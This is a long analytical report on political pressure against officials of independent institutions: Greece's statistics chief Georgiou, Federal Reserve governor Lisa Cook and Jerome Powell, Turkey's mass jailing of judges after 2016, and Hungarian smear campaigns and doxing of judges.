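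The ECtHR's judgment in *Georgiou v. Greece* (14 March 2023) dealt only with the conviction for breach of duty. Georgiou had asked Greece's highest criminal court to refer a question about EU law to the CJEU, and that court ignored his request without giving reasons. The ECtHR held that this had made the proceedings unfair and that Greece should reopen them if he asked. The judges did not find that he was innocent or that anyone had prosecuted him for political reasons, although Xafa, who has defended him in a series of articles, calls the judgment a vindication.

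Greece challenged the judgment in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July, almost twelve years after the first accusation. It is unclear whether a Greek court has reopened the case since. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) describes an ordeal that caused him great personal and financial harm. Georgiou has called his legal troubles "always a little bit tiring to the heart to think about."

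The prosecutions did not change the deficit figures, and Georgiou served his full term at ELSTAT, leaving in 2015. Any chilling effect on later statisticians is harder to detect.

### Lisa Cook

Lisa Cook is one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The governors vote on interest rates with some of the heads of the Fed's regional banks. President Joe Biden appointed Cook to a term that runs until 2038. President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower rates, and a vacancy would let him nominate someone who agrees with him.

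On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted on social media a letter he had written to the attorney general. In it he accused Cook of claiming two homes at once as her principal residence in 2021, the year before she joined the board, to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she must resign. Two days after that he told reporters that he would fire her if she didn't, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal, citing "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct" and, at the least, gross negligence. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

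The allegation is specific enough that documents and testimony could largely settle it. Lenders tend to offer better terms on a main home, so a borrower who knowingly misstates where she lives may be committing fraud. Cook denies any wrongdoing. The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports her lawyers' claim that she inadvertently described an Atlanta property as a primary residence. ABC News' *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member* (2026) reports that they also called the description "one stray reference" in a mortgage document. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, and Pulte predicted an indictment. More than a year after his letter, prosecutors had not charged her.

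Cook says the mortgage allegation is a pretext and that Trump wanted her out over interest rates. It is hard to believe that anyone weighed the evidence in the half-hour between Pulte's post and the demand that she resign.

Cook sued, and on 9 September 2025 a federal district court ordered that she remain in office while the case continued. Six days later, an appeals court declined to suspend the order. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, and on 29 June 2026 the Court refused by five votes to four. Roberts wrote for the majority, which included Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices.

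Roberts decided the case on procedure. The Federal Reserve Act gives governors fourteen-year terms and lets the president remove them only "for cause," but it does not mention a hearing. In 1901 and 1903, however, the Court had stated that an officer with a fixed term must get notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts reasoned that because Congress wrote the Act in 1913, after those decisions, the Act includes the same requirement.

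Roberts required only a modest procedure. A governor must get some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline for responding. She has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president, and an exchange of written documents may be enough. The government argued that Trump's first social media post had served as notice. Roberts disagreed, because the post did not invite a reply or clearly state the charge.

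The two sides also disagreed about what counts as cause. The government mainly argued that only the president could decide, and alternatively that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook wanted to limit cause to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. Roberts rejected all three positions. He set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, but he did not say whether a wrong entry on a mortgage form would meet it.

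The majority also held that courts may keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. Roberts pointed out that without that power, a president could remove someone on weak grounds and keep her out until the litigation ended. Igor Tuleya was suspended before any trial and lost more than two years of work, whereas Cook has kept voting on interest rates.

The ruling is narrow. The justices did not examine the mortgage documents, which were not in the record, or decide whether Cook had done anything wrong. The majority also did not adopt the district court's rule that a governor's conduct before taking office can never be cause for removal. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the district court's order did not forbid Trump "from trying again." If he did, Cook could return to court.

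Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the alleged fraud was sufficient cause. Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett objected mainly that the majority had settled hard questions too early, and Neil Gorsuch joined Alito's opinion.

On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had dismissed without giving a cause. The reasoning extends to the agencies that oversee labour relations and product safety, among others (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far, though the Court left open whether some other bodies might qualify. A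 president does not need allegations drawn from mortgage files to remove an official he can dismiss at will, so such allegations are most useful against officials whose tenure the law still protects.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump wrote on the day of the ruling that he would take "appropriate action immediately." In early August 2026 the White House sent Cook a letter saying that he was considering removing her and giving her three weeks to answer. According to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026), the White House alleged crimes punishable by up to 30 years in prison. It also argued that her conduct was gross negligence even if it was not a crime. Under that theory the government would not have to show that she meant to deceive anyone, and her lawyers come close to conceding the negligence when they explain the entry as a careless mistake.

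On 7 October Trump set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to advise whether there was cause to remove Cook. Roberts had written in his opinion that President William Howard Taft once convened a committee of that name before dismissing two officials, but that the law did not require anything so formal. The members of Trump's committee are his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, Andrea Lucas of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling. Cook's lawyer Abbe Lowell objected that Hassett had already said there was cause to fire her, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*.

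The rules provide for a closed, transcribed hearing of no more than four hours, at which Justice Department lawyers may question Cook. Her answers could presumably help prosecutors, since the same department has investigated her for a crime. Staying away also carried a risk, because officials wrote on 3 November that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. She declined to attend, and Lowell called the panel a façade for a decision already made, as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported.

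EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026) reports that the White House moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December. Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that Cook and the Justice Department have jointly asked the district court to pause her lawsuit. If the committee recommends removal and Trump acts on it, the courts will probably have to decide whether the alleged conduct is serious enough to justify removing her, a question Roberts left open.

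### Jerome Powell

On 11 January 2026, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the bank with grand jury subpoenas and threatened him with an indictment. The stated ground was his testimony to a Senate committee in June 2025, which partly concerned the costly renovation of the bank's headquarters. Prosecutors wanted to know whether he had misled the senators. Powell said the real reason was that the Federal Reserve had set interest rates on its own judgment instead of following the president's preferences.

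Prosecutors investigated whether a central banker had lied to Congress about a renovation costing about $2.5 billion. Lying to Congress is a crime, and a project of that size deserves scrutiny, but Congress has its own ways of questioning a central banker, and prosecutors rarely pursue a few disputed sentences from a long hearing. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the Justice Department later dropped the case.

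Politics may also have helped. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator on the committee that handles Federal Reserve nominations, said in January that he would oppose any nominee until the matter was resolved. Powell's term as chair was due to end in May, so the investigation threatened to delay the appointment of the successor Trump wanted. Kevin Warsh has since taken over as chair.

### How long the pressure lasted and what it cost

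Cook had a court order protecting her fifteen days after Trump's letter, and Powell's case was over within months. Żurek waited nearly four years for a judgment, and Georgiou waited far longer. The difference is partly that the ECtHR normally takes a case only after the applicant has tried the domestic courts, so its rulings usually come too late to prevent the harm. A domestic judge who can suspend a dismissal or cancel a subpoena can limit the harm while it is happening. In Greece, though, the authorities were able to keep reviving the case against Georgiou even after some domestic judges ruled for him.

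It also matters whether the allegation concerns the official's job or her private life, because her institution may have no obvious role in helping her with a private matter. The subpoenas in Powell's case went to the Federal Reserve, so it had its own reason to resist them and its own lawyers to do so. The allegation against Cook concerns her personal mortgage. When reporters asked Warsh in October whether he or the Federal Reserve would take part in the hearing on her, he said "not to my knowledge."

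Cook's victory in June protected her from sudden dismissal but could not stop the process of removing her. The White House has since added the missing steps (a letter, a deadline and a hearing), and each has meant more work for her lawyers and more headlines about mortgage fraud. A right to a fair procedure is still valuable, but it works best when someone independent runs the procedure, and the president chose the committee in Cook's case.

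All four officials appear to have stood by the position that got them into trouble, but their cases are well known partly because they fought back.

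## Mass dismissal and arrest of judges in Turkey

In 2015, two Turkish judges went to prison over their decisions, unlike any of the officials described so far. In the year after the coup attempt of July 2016, Turkey jailed more than 2,400 judges and prosecutors. Most official figures count the two professions together because both answer to the High Council of Judges and Prosecutors.

### Metin Özçelik and Mustafa Başer

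In April 2015 a journalist and 62 law-enforcement officers were in pre-trial detention in Istanbul. Prosecutors accused them of plotting against the government as followers of Fethullah Gülen. Only the city's ten magistrates could rule on detention during an investigation, and they also heard objections to one another's orders. The detainees' lawyers complained that the magistrates rejected every request in identical terms. On 20 April the lawyers asked an ordinary criminal court to disqualify all ten and free their clients, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Başer and Özçelik v. Türkiye* (2022).

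Metin Özçelik, the judge of that court, disqualified the magistrates on 24 April and passed the requests for release to Mustafa Başer, the judge of another criminal court. Başer spent the next day, a Saturday, drafting orders to release all 63. When a chief clerk questioned whether the court had the power to do this, he told her that he would bear any consequences.

A magistrate declared the orders void the same day, and prosecutors refused to carry them out. On 27 April the judicial council suspended both judges by five votes to two. Each judge was in prison six days after his ruling. In 2017 the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest criminal court, sentenced them to ten years for membership in an armed terrorist organization and abuse of power. It acquitted them of trying to overthrow the government.

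The ECtHR acknowledged that the two judges had broken procedural rules. Özçelik took the requests directly from the lawyers and did not register them until the following evening, and the law allowed only magistrates to decide on detention. But the law that created the magistrates' courts did not say who could disqualify a magistrate, and even the council conceded that this had caused doubt. Başer had also rejected a similar request in March, which makes it less likely that he was working for the detainees.

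The ECtHR did not think bad procedure was enough to make an objective observer suspect terrorism. Prosecutors read a sermon by Gülen as a coded instruction, because he had published it the day before the lawyers filed their requests and prayed in it for prisoners to go free. The government later produced a letter to a criminal judge, supposedly signed by Gülen, from a USB stick that police had seized in July 2016. The letter would be real evidence if genuine, but it can't explain an arrest made more than a year before the seizure, and the ECtHR left it aside.

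The two council members who voted against the suspension objected that their colleagues were punishing judges for judicial decisions. Özçelik and Başer told the ECtHR that both dissenters were dismissed and detained after the coup attempt.

### July and August 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, a group of soldiers bombed the parliament building, attacked the president's hotel and fired on demonstrators. More than 250 people died. The authorities blamed Gülen's movement and began acting against judges within hours. The European Court of Human Rights describes most of what followed in *Turan and Others v. Turkey* (2021).

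On 16 July Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation and sent the police a list of judges and prosecutors to detain. The judicial council suspended 2,745 of them the same day, 2,204 from the ordinary courts and 541 from the administrative courts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Coup attempt shakes up Turkish judiciary with big shift, detentions reported*. The ECtHR puts the total at 2,735. The media published versions of the list. Human Rights Watch's *Turkey*, an investigation from the weeks after the coup attempt, describes one judge on the list who learned by text message that the council had cancelled his leave. He took a bus back to his post and came to a police identity check.

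On 17 July the highest ordinary court and the highest administrative court took away the powers of their members who were on the prosecutor's list. Magistrates began jailing judges the next day. There were 1,684 judges and prosecutors in prison by 27 July, and on 31 July a court froze the assets of 3,048.

Suspension lasts only three months, so the government needed a way to make the removals permanent. It declared a state of emergency on 20 July and issued Legislative Decree 667 three days later. The decree let the judicial council dismiss, without a conviction, any judge or prosecutor it "considered" to belong to, or to have links with, a group that the National Security Council had found harmful to national security. On 24 August the judicial council dismissed 2,847 people in one decision, without individual hearings. It dismissed another 1,393 over the following months.

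In a July 2017 ruling, the Constitutional Court said that 4,664 had been investigated, 4,424 dismissed and 2,431 jailed since the coup attempt, and that courts had released 1,311 pending trial. These figures come from *Top court*, a report on the ruling by the Stockholm Center for Freedom. Exiles linked to the Gülen movement run the center, but the figures are close to those that the Turkish government and the applicants gave the ECtHR.

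The council's deputy head, Mehmet Yılmaz, explained the speed to reporters on 19 July by saying that an investigation had already been under way for two years. That is plausible, and it explains how the council could name more than 2,700 people in a day. But it also means the council had compiled much of its information before the coup attempt, so a name on the list was not evidence that the person had taken part.

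### The government's case and the individual proof

The government argued that the movement differed from an ordinary criminal group because Gülen's followers had spent years placing members in the courts, the police and the media, and those who became judges took instructions from the movement's hierarchy on the cases before them. When the council dismissed the 2,847, it reasoned that citizens cannot get a fair trial from a judge who obeys someone outside the state. That reasoning is hard to dispute if the judges did take such instructions.

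The allegation of Gülenist infiltration predated 2016. Özçelik and Başer themselves told the ECtHR that opposition parties and civic groups had complained of it since 2010, when the ruling party was still defending the movement. Human Rights Watch also warned in 2014 that powerful factions could influence Turkish judges. Gülen denied any role in the coup attempt.

Evidence that a network existed does not show that a particular judge belonged to it. Yılmaz said the council had carefully scrutinized each document to spare people with no link to the group, the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah reported. But the council dismissed the first 2,847 people 32 days after the decree, or about 89 per day. That left little time for each person, even with two years of files to draw on.

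The detention orders relied heavily on the council's decisions. The council had suspended judges after the prosecutor named them as suspects, citing files and intelligence reports. Magistrates then jailed the judges mainly because the council had suspended them and the prosecutor had asked for an investigation. When one judge asked a prosecutor for the evidence against him, he heard that the council had supplied a list and that there was a secrecy order. Human Rights Watch examined orders against eight judges and two prosecutors and found no evidence of individual wrongdoing in them. The sample is small, but the ECtHR later described much the same reasoning in hundreds of cases.

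Prosecutors' questions suggest what they took for signs of membership. They asked judges which schools they, their wives and their children had attended, whether they had given money to charity, and whom they had supported in the council's 2014 elections. One judge had to say whether anyone had encouraged him not to vote for the ruling party. Gülen's movement was known for its schools, so the questions about education had some logic, but many families had used those schools while the movement was the government's ally. The council also counted official conduct as a sign. According to a 2022 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, it treated the failure of four judges and prosecutors to take up new postings, allegedly for health reasons, as an organized protest.

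The authorities had more evidence against some suspects, such as witness statements or signs that the person used ByLock, an encrypted messaging service that the authorities associated with the movement. The quality of this evidence varied. Practice Source's *European Court of Human Rights faults Turkey for detaining 82 judges* reports that, in a later case involving 82 judges and prosecutors, the ECtHR found no statement in the files that referred to concrete and specific facts.

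One of the magistrates who ordered detentions seems to have been frightened too. A defence lawyer told Human Rights Watch that the magistrate had complained in open court of endless phone calls since morning and "incredible pressure." The magistrate then jailed the suspects, and a 13-page written decision appeared ten minutes later.

### Alparslan Altan and the exception for offenders caught in the act

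Alparslan Altan had been a judge of the Constitutional Court since 2010 and was its vice-president until 2015. Turkish law gave him unusually strong protection from arrest. The European Court of Human Rights' *Alparslan Altan v. Turkey* (2019) explains that only the full Constitutional Court could open an investigation of one of its members or approve his detention. The law made an exception when police caught a judge in the act of committing a serious offence (*in flagrante delicto*).

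Some such exception is necessary, because police who find a judge stabbing someone should not have to wait for his colleagues to vote. Turkey's criminal procedure code keeps the exception fairly narrow. It covers an offence in progress, an offender chased and caught straight afterwards, and someone found with items showing that he committed an offence very recently.

Police arrested Altan on 16 July 2016, but nobody accused him of doing anything during the coup attempt. Four days later a magistrate jailed him and thirteen other suspects, nearly all of them senior judges, in a single order. The magistrate reasoned that membership in an armed organization is a continuing offence, committed for as long as a person belongs, so police who arrest a member catch him in the act and his protection lapses. The Court of Cassation adopted this reasoning in a leading judgment in October 2017.

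When the police arrive, membership is only a suspicion. Altan's protection was meant to ensure that someone other than a prosecutor examined such a suspicion before Altan was imprisoned. If the suspicion itself removes the protection, a prosecutor can bypass it by choosing this charge.

In April 2019 the ECtHR held by six votes to one that the Turkish interpretation was "manifestly unreasonable" and the detention unlawful. It also held that the emergency did not justify the detention, because the authorities had jailed Altan under ordinary laws that the emergency had not changed. Harun Mert, who sat as the Turkish judge, dissented, arguing that the Turkish rule settled only which procedure applied and that prosecutors still needed evidence of membership.

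The ECtHR found, by the same majority, that there had been no reasonable suspicion against Altan when the magistrate jailed him. The earliest evidence was an anonymous witness's statement of 4 August, more than two weeks after he was jailed. The Constitutional Court dismissed him the same day, citing "information from the social environment" and its members' shared opinion.

The evidence that prosecutors eventually assembled was mixed. A former court official accused of membership in the movement said he became certain that Altan belonged to it because Altan was always in the minority in cases involving its members. Altan had said from the start that his dissenting opinions were the only possible basis for the accusation, and this testimony partly supports him. Other evidence was more concrete. In ByLock messages, suspected members discussed cases pending before the Constitutional Court and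 praised a dissent by "Selahattin," which the former official said was Altan's codename. Investigators also matched the location of Altan's phone with that of a line the movement had allegedly supplied to "Selahattin." A court might have given this evidence weight in a fair trial, but the magistrate had none of it in July 2016.

The ECtHR awarded Altan €10,000. Six weeks earlier, the Court of Cassation had sentenced him to eleven years and three months in prison. The ECtHR had ruled only on his initial detention, so its judgment left that sentence in place.

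In June 2021 the ECtHR ruled the same way for Erdal Tercan, the other Constitutional Court judge arrested after the coup attempt. According to Law and Pluralism's *Tercan v. Turkey*, the court warned that the broad reading of the exception could apply to anyone with judicial immunity, including members of parliament.

### Turan and the cases that followed

In June 2020 Turkey's Constitutional Court declined to follow the ECtHR. It acknowledged that ECtHR judgments are binding but said that it was for Turkish courts to interpret Turkish law. It gave a second justification for jailing ordinary judges, whose special protection covers only offences connected with their work. The court said that joining a terrorist organization is a personal offence, so no special procedure applied.

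The ECtHR rejected this argument in *Turan and Others*, and Judge Pauliine Koskelo explained in a separate opinion why it fails. The government's main complaint was that these judges decided cases on the movement's orders, so it could hardly also maintain that their membership had nothing to do with their work.

*Turan* combined the complaints of 427 judges and prosecutors. On 23 November 2021 the ECtHR held unanimously that their initial detention had been unlawful. The applicants had also complained that there was no reasonable suspicion against them, that their detention had lasted too long and that they had no effective way to challenge it. The court declined by six votes to one to examine these complaints, saying that it had thousands of similar applications and that going through them one by one would take too long.

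Koskelo voted for this outcome "with great misgivings." She wrote that international supervision reaches its "practical limits" when violations happen on a large scale and domestic courts offer no protection. The one dissenter, Egidijus Kūris, accepted the result but not the official wording that there was "no need to examine" the other complaints, because he thought they had merit. Kaplankaya (2022), in *Turan and Others v. Turkey*, called the judgment a white flag. That is harsh, but the court gave up a good deal by deciding not to examine whether there was any evidence against 427 jailed judges.

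Each applicant received €5,000, regardless of how long they had been detained. The court refused compensation for lost earnings because the case concerned detention, not dismissal. By then Turkish courts had convicted most of the 427 at first instance and acquitted about sixteen.

Later judgments mostly followed the same pattern, but in June 2022 the ECtHR examined the evidence against 50 other judges and prosecutors and found no reasonable suspicion, as Turkish Minute reported. Practice Source's running count of judges and prosecutors who had won such cases reached 929. Another 51 won in March 2025 and also received €5,000 each, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey for pretrial detention of 51 judges, prosecutors*. On 1 July 2026 the European Court of Human Rights (2026) still had 22,566 applications of all kinds pending against Turkey.

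### How many returned

Recent official totals are vague. SON TV's *15 Temmuz'un yargı bilançosu* (2026), published on the tenth anniversary of the coup attempt, puts the dismissals at more than 4,000 and says that new appointments filled the vacancies. The Turkish service of the German broadcaster DW had earlier reported 4,156, which is lower than the Constitutional Court's figure of 4,424, perhaps because it excludes some people who had been reinstated.

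The judicial council reinstated 82 people in May 2017 after reviewing their cases again, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey reinstates 82 judges, prosecutors dismissed over suspected ties with FETÖ* (2017). (FETÖ is the government's name for the movement.) Bianet's *Top court rules for reinstatement of 178 judges, prosecutors dismissed* reported that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, later ordered 178 more reinstated and compensated, and that 122 of them were back at work by October 2022. Together they are about 260 people, or 6 percent of the 4,424.

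Acquitted judges and prosecutors did not necessarily get their jobs back. In 2019 the head of the Court of Cassation said that prosecutors had charged 3,495 of those dismissed, and that courts had so far convicted 1,344 and acquitted 534, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Only 95 of 4156 judges and prosecutors fired after coup in Turkey*. More than a quarter of the verdicts were acquittals, about twice the number of known reinstatements. The council could dismiss someone over a supposed link that would never support a conviction. Reinstatement was not always secure either, since the council later opened a new review of judges whom the Council of State had reinstated, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fresh probe brought against returning judiciary members*.

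### Replacing judges instead of frightening them

Poland's Disciplinary Chamber suspended only six judges over their rulings. Pressure on that scale depends on a chilling effect, and some judges are not easily frightened. Mass dismissal changes who decides the cases, so it does not depend on fear, although it presumably causes a lot of it.

The UN rapporteur García-Sayán said Turkey dismissed around 30 percent of its judges and prosecutors. If that is right, it had roughly 15,000 before July 2016 and a little over 10,000 afterwards. The Turkish Ministry of Justice now counts 26,719, so even if everyone who kept their post had stayed, about six in ten of today's judges and prosecutors would have started after the coup attempt. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, since the number had already risen well above its 2002 level of 9,349 before the coup attempt. But the people who choose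 and promote the newcomers have had an unusual opportunity to shape the courts. In December 2024 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded that the executive dominates the judicial council by design, according to MEDEL's *Joint third party intervention in Kavala v. Turkey case*.

The remaining judges also learn different lessons from the two methods. The jailing of Özçelik and Başer was a clear warning against releasing suspected Gülenists. In 2016 a judge could be dismissed and arrested over a school, a donation or an acquaintance from years earlier, which no future ruling could undo. A nervous judge would probably conclude that it was safest to look loyal in general, and that could affect many more cases than a warning against one type of ruling.

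The scale of the dismissals and arrests also weakened the usual sources of help. Human Rights Watch spoke to a lawyer who had waited for hours at a courthouse with close to 100 detained judges and prosecutors because many of the lawyers assigned to them were afraid and refused to act. Mass dismissals are also harder to reverse. A single suspended judge can return to a largely unchanged court, but the roughly 260 people Turkey reinstated would make up about 1 percent of its present judges and prosecutors.

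Few governments could dismiss judges on this scale at will. Turkey's government could cite a violent coup attempt, and it had emergency powers to dismiss people by category and a council willing to use them. In normal times, even the Turkish council works case by case. By early August 2026, it had handled 525 disciplinary cases that year and penalized 333 people, half of them with a warning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye dismisses 84 judges, prosecutors in 2026* (2026). The 2016 detentions, however, did not require emergency powers. Magistrates ordered them under ordinary criminal law, using a reading of the caught-in-the-act exception that Turkey's highest courts have continued to defend.

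## Smear campaigns and publication of personal details

A smear campaign is a coordinated series of publications meant to discredit a person rather than dispute their decisions. A newspaper cannot suspend or arrest a judge, but it can run hostile headlines about her for weeks. This requires no minister's signature, so a government that benefits can say that the press is free.

### How a campaign is built

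A campaign usually starts when an officeholder does something visible, such as giving an interview. A small or anonymous outlet makes the first accusation. Larger outlets report that the accusation was made, so they don't have to vouch for it. After a few days, politicians and senior officials can comment on the "scandal" as if it had arisen by itself. Each comment gives the outlets another story, and commentators demand that the officeholder resign.

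Someone may also complain to a prosecutor or a disciplinary body. Filing a complaint costs almost nothing, and it lets newspapers write, accurately, that an investigation is possible. The officeholder then has to worry about a legal case as well as her reputation.

Two Hungarian campaigns from 2022 are unusually well documented because the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that sided with the judges, kept dated records of them.

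### Csaba Vasvári and the British press

Csaba Vasvári, a Budapest judge and spokesman of the National Judicial Council, said in an interview published on the Guardian's website on 14 August 2022 that judges had for years seen attempts to influence them from inside and outside the courts. His main example came from leaked files in a corruption case, which suggested that György Schadl, the head of the bailiffs' chamber, had asked senior court officials to get rid of a judge. Vasvári added that political overreach came from all sides.

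The next day, the pro-government daily Magyar Nemzet published an unsigned reply online about Vasvári's Wikipedia page, from which a passage on his rulings after the Budapest riots of autumn 2006 had disappeared. Police had beaten and arrested many people during those riots, when the left-wing politician Ferenc Gyurcsány was prime minister. In the best-known case, Vasvári sentenced Dániel Dukán, a 23-year-old student with visible injuries, to two and a half years in prison for violence against an official, much more than prosecutors had asked for.

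The story's facts were doubtful from the start. According to the missing passage, an appeal court had overturned Dukán's conviction and found Vasvári biased. Magyar Nemzet admitted this was partly wrong, since Dukán himself said he had lost the appeal too. The news site Origo repeated the story the same day, but reported that the appeal court had reduced the sentence to a suspended one.

On 16 August the judicial council rejected any suggestion that a serving judge had worked for a "terror regime." It said that discrediting a judge for propaganda purposes was unacceptable and that criticizing how the courts are run is not an attack on the country. Magyar Nemzet followed with two more articles. One, taken largely from the anonymous blog Tűzfalcsoport, complained that the council was protecting an "activist judge." The other reported that the passage was back on Wikipedia. A columnist then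 called Vasvári a "shameless blood judge," and on 20 August Zsolt Bayer, a founding member of Fidesz, called him a bastard and wrote, "Sweep him out of there!"

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Smear Campaign Against a Hungarian Judge* reproduces six pieces, leaving out reposts. Four come from Magyar Nemzet, one from Origo and one from Bayer's blog. Only the "blood judge" column discussed the Schadl affair at any length, arguing that no court had convicted anyone and that the government had dropped the deputy minister involved.

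### The meeting with the US ambassador

On 5 October 2022 the council formally warned György Senyei, head of the National Office for the Judiciary, which runs the Hungarian courts, that he was acting unlawfully. He had classified the results of an internal inquiry into the Schadl affair and refused to show them to the council.

Three weeks later Vasvári and Tamás Matusik, who handled the council's international relations, visited the US ambassador, David Pressman. Pressman posted about the visit on Twitter on 27 October (Insight Hungary, 2022).

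The next day Tűzfalcsoport wrote that Pressman had "called in" two Hungarian judges. Magyar Nemzet, Origo and the news channel Hír TV took up the story within hours. Also on 28 October, a man named István Tényi asked prosecutors to investigate unknown persons for abuse of authority, citing the blog post as evidence. By 30 October Origo and public television were reporting that the judges should resign.

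Officials then joined in. On 1 November Imre Vejkey, who chaired parliament's justice committee, described the meeting as interference in the Hungarian judiciary. He later said that if he had a case before either judge, especially one about Christian values, he would object that the judge was biased. On 4 November Senyei said the meeting's justification and lawfulness were "clearly disputable." On 9 November Gergely Gulyás, the minister in charge of the prime minister's office, said the visit showed the two judges' attitude to independence.

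Amnesty International Hungary and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2023) lists 459 items published by at least 37 outlets between 28 October and 31 December. At least 31 of the items appeared in the first three days. The total overstates the attention paid to the judges, because it counts reprints separately and many late entries seem to be mainly about Ambassador Pressman. The last 48 entries include a headline about American money for the Hungarian left that ran on 20 regional sites on 2 December, and another about Pressman meeting an opposition politician that ran on 19 of those sites a week later. Most of the regional sites belong to one publisher, Mediaworks.

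A reader in a provincial town would still have seen the story on her local news site, on television and in the free paper, and might not have known how closely these sources were connected.

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Smear Campaign Against the Members of the National Judicial Council* sorts the coverage under seven headings, some of which describe tone rather than content. Most of the coverage falls into five groups when sorted by content.

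| Accusation | Example | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Improper contact | The judges went to the embassy without the council's authorization | Yes, from the council's rules and minutes |
| Breach of law | The meeting violated the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations | Yes, by legal analysis |
| Serving a foreign power | The judges "run to the master's feet" when he whistles | No |
| Political past | Vasvári jailed innocent protesters in 2006 to help the left | In part: the rulings are on record, his motive is not |
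| Mockery | A "leaked" transcript in which Pressman offers the judges sentencing advice | It appears to be satire |

### Whether the meeting was improper

The most serious criticism came from András Varga Zs., the president of the Kúria and a member of the council by virtue of his office. He objected that the council had never put relations with the embassy on its agenda, that its president should have authorized the visit, and that nobody knew what the judges had told a foreign government's representative. He also disliked the venue, since judges normally receive ambassadors in their own offices. In mid-November he added that the Vienna Convention requires an embassy to conduct official business through the host country's foreign ministry.

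The council replied on 31 October that such meetings were normal and that Tünde Handó, Senyei's predecessor and a government ally, had also met the US ambassador. According to Telex's *The US Embassy in Budapest speaks out against state media's attack*, Varga called this statement an attempt to cover up the members' behaviour. He also claimed that the file's metadata showed Vasvári had edited it. The council discussed the matter on 2 November and found no sign that the visit had affected the judges' independence or breached their ethics. The embassy described the coverage as a coordinated attack, apparently meant to frighten people who wanted to talk to American officials.

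Varga's point about authorization is reasonable, since two members of a fifteen-member body probably should not discuss its work with a foreign government unless the others know. But that is a matter for the council's internal rules, and the council backed the two members. The treaty argument is weaker, because it would make many ordinary courtesy calls unlawful. On 16 November the news site Mandiner reported that Varga had received Pressman in his own office.

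Matusik and Vasvári asked for protection and a fair hearing. Varga replied that he spoke up only for judges of the Kúria. Senyei held that a judge who represents the council in public becomes a public figure and must tolerate more criticism, though not attacks on human dignity. European associations of judges defended the two men. Neither man resigned. Tényi's complaint does not seem to have led to a charge.

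In *The Schadl–Völner case and the battered independence of Hungarian courts*, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee calls the campaign retaliation for the council's questions about that affair. The timing fits, since the attacks began a few days after the council published the minutes of its October meeting. But they also began one day after Pressman's post, and pro-government papers had been attacking him on other grounds, so the campaign may have had both motives.

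### The leaked list of 2025

In 2022 the newspapers attacked two judges who had spoken in public, and three years later they also attacked judges who had not. On 31 October 2025 someone posted a database of nearly 200,000 people on LeakBase, a site for stolen data, according to Daily News Hungary's *Russian, Chinese hackers leaked Tisza supporters' data*. The database appeared to list users of Tisza Világ, an app linked to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, then in opposition. It contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses.

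The investigative news site Átlátszó reported that Tisza said the data had been stolen and hinted at the government or Russian hackers, while pro-government media, which claimed to have seen the party's internal messages, treated it as a leak. The list's accuracy was also uncertain. A Magyar Nemzet journalist found his own registration on it, but several people named in the press said they had never used the app.

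Someone then turned the data into an interactive map that let anyone look up home addresses. Mediaworks papers published the map too, according to Portfolio's *Egy éve nyomoznak a Tisza Világ adatszivárgás-ügyben, de gyanúsított továbbra sincs* (2026).

Matusik's *Doxing Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes what happened to the judges on the list. Doxing means publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment. Matusik is hardly neutral, but his account is specific. An anonymous blog searched the list for judges, named three and questioned their independence. It added that a judge of the Kúria might also be on the list. Pro-government outlets spread the story, though some left out the names. A columnist who had helped found Fidesz called for the judges' dismissal. Matusik writes that none of the three had ever expressed a political view in public.

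The same columnist had also begun listing judges in February 2025, after they took part in a demonstration for judicial independence. He told government supporters to accuse them of bias and stay away from their hearings. If litigants followed this advice, being listed could disrupt a judge's daily work even if nobody disciplined her.

Mandiner asked the National Office for the Judiciary whether the judges on the leaked list could stay in office. The office answered that judges may not join parties or engage in political activity, and that a court president who officially learned of a violation would take the necessary measures. Varga said in an unsolicited statement that the Kúria was ready to conduct "the appropriate proceedings" if there was accurate, verifiable evidence about a specific person.

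Both answers are legally defensible, and Varga's condition gave the judges some protection, since a stolen list of doubtful accuracy would not meet it. But neither man condemned the publication of judges' names and addresses, and both raised the possibility of discipline. Matusik also points out that Varga can request disciplinary proceedings only against judges of his own court, and cannot conduct them himself.

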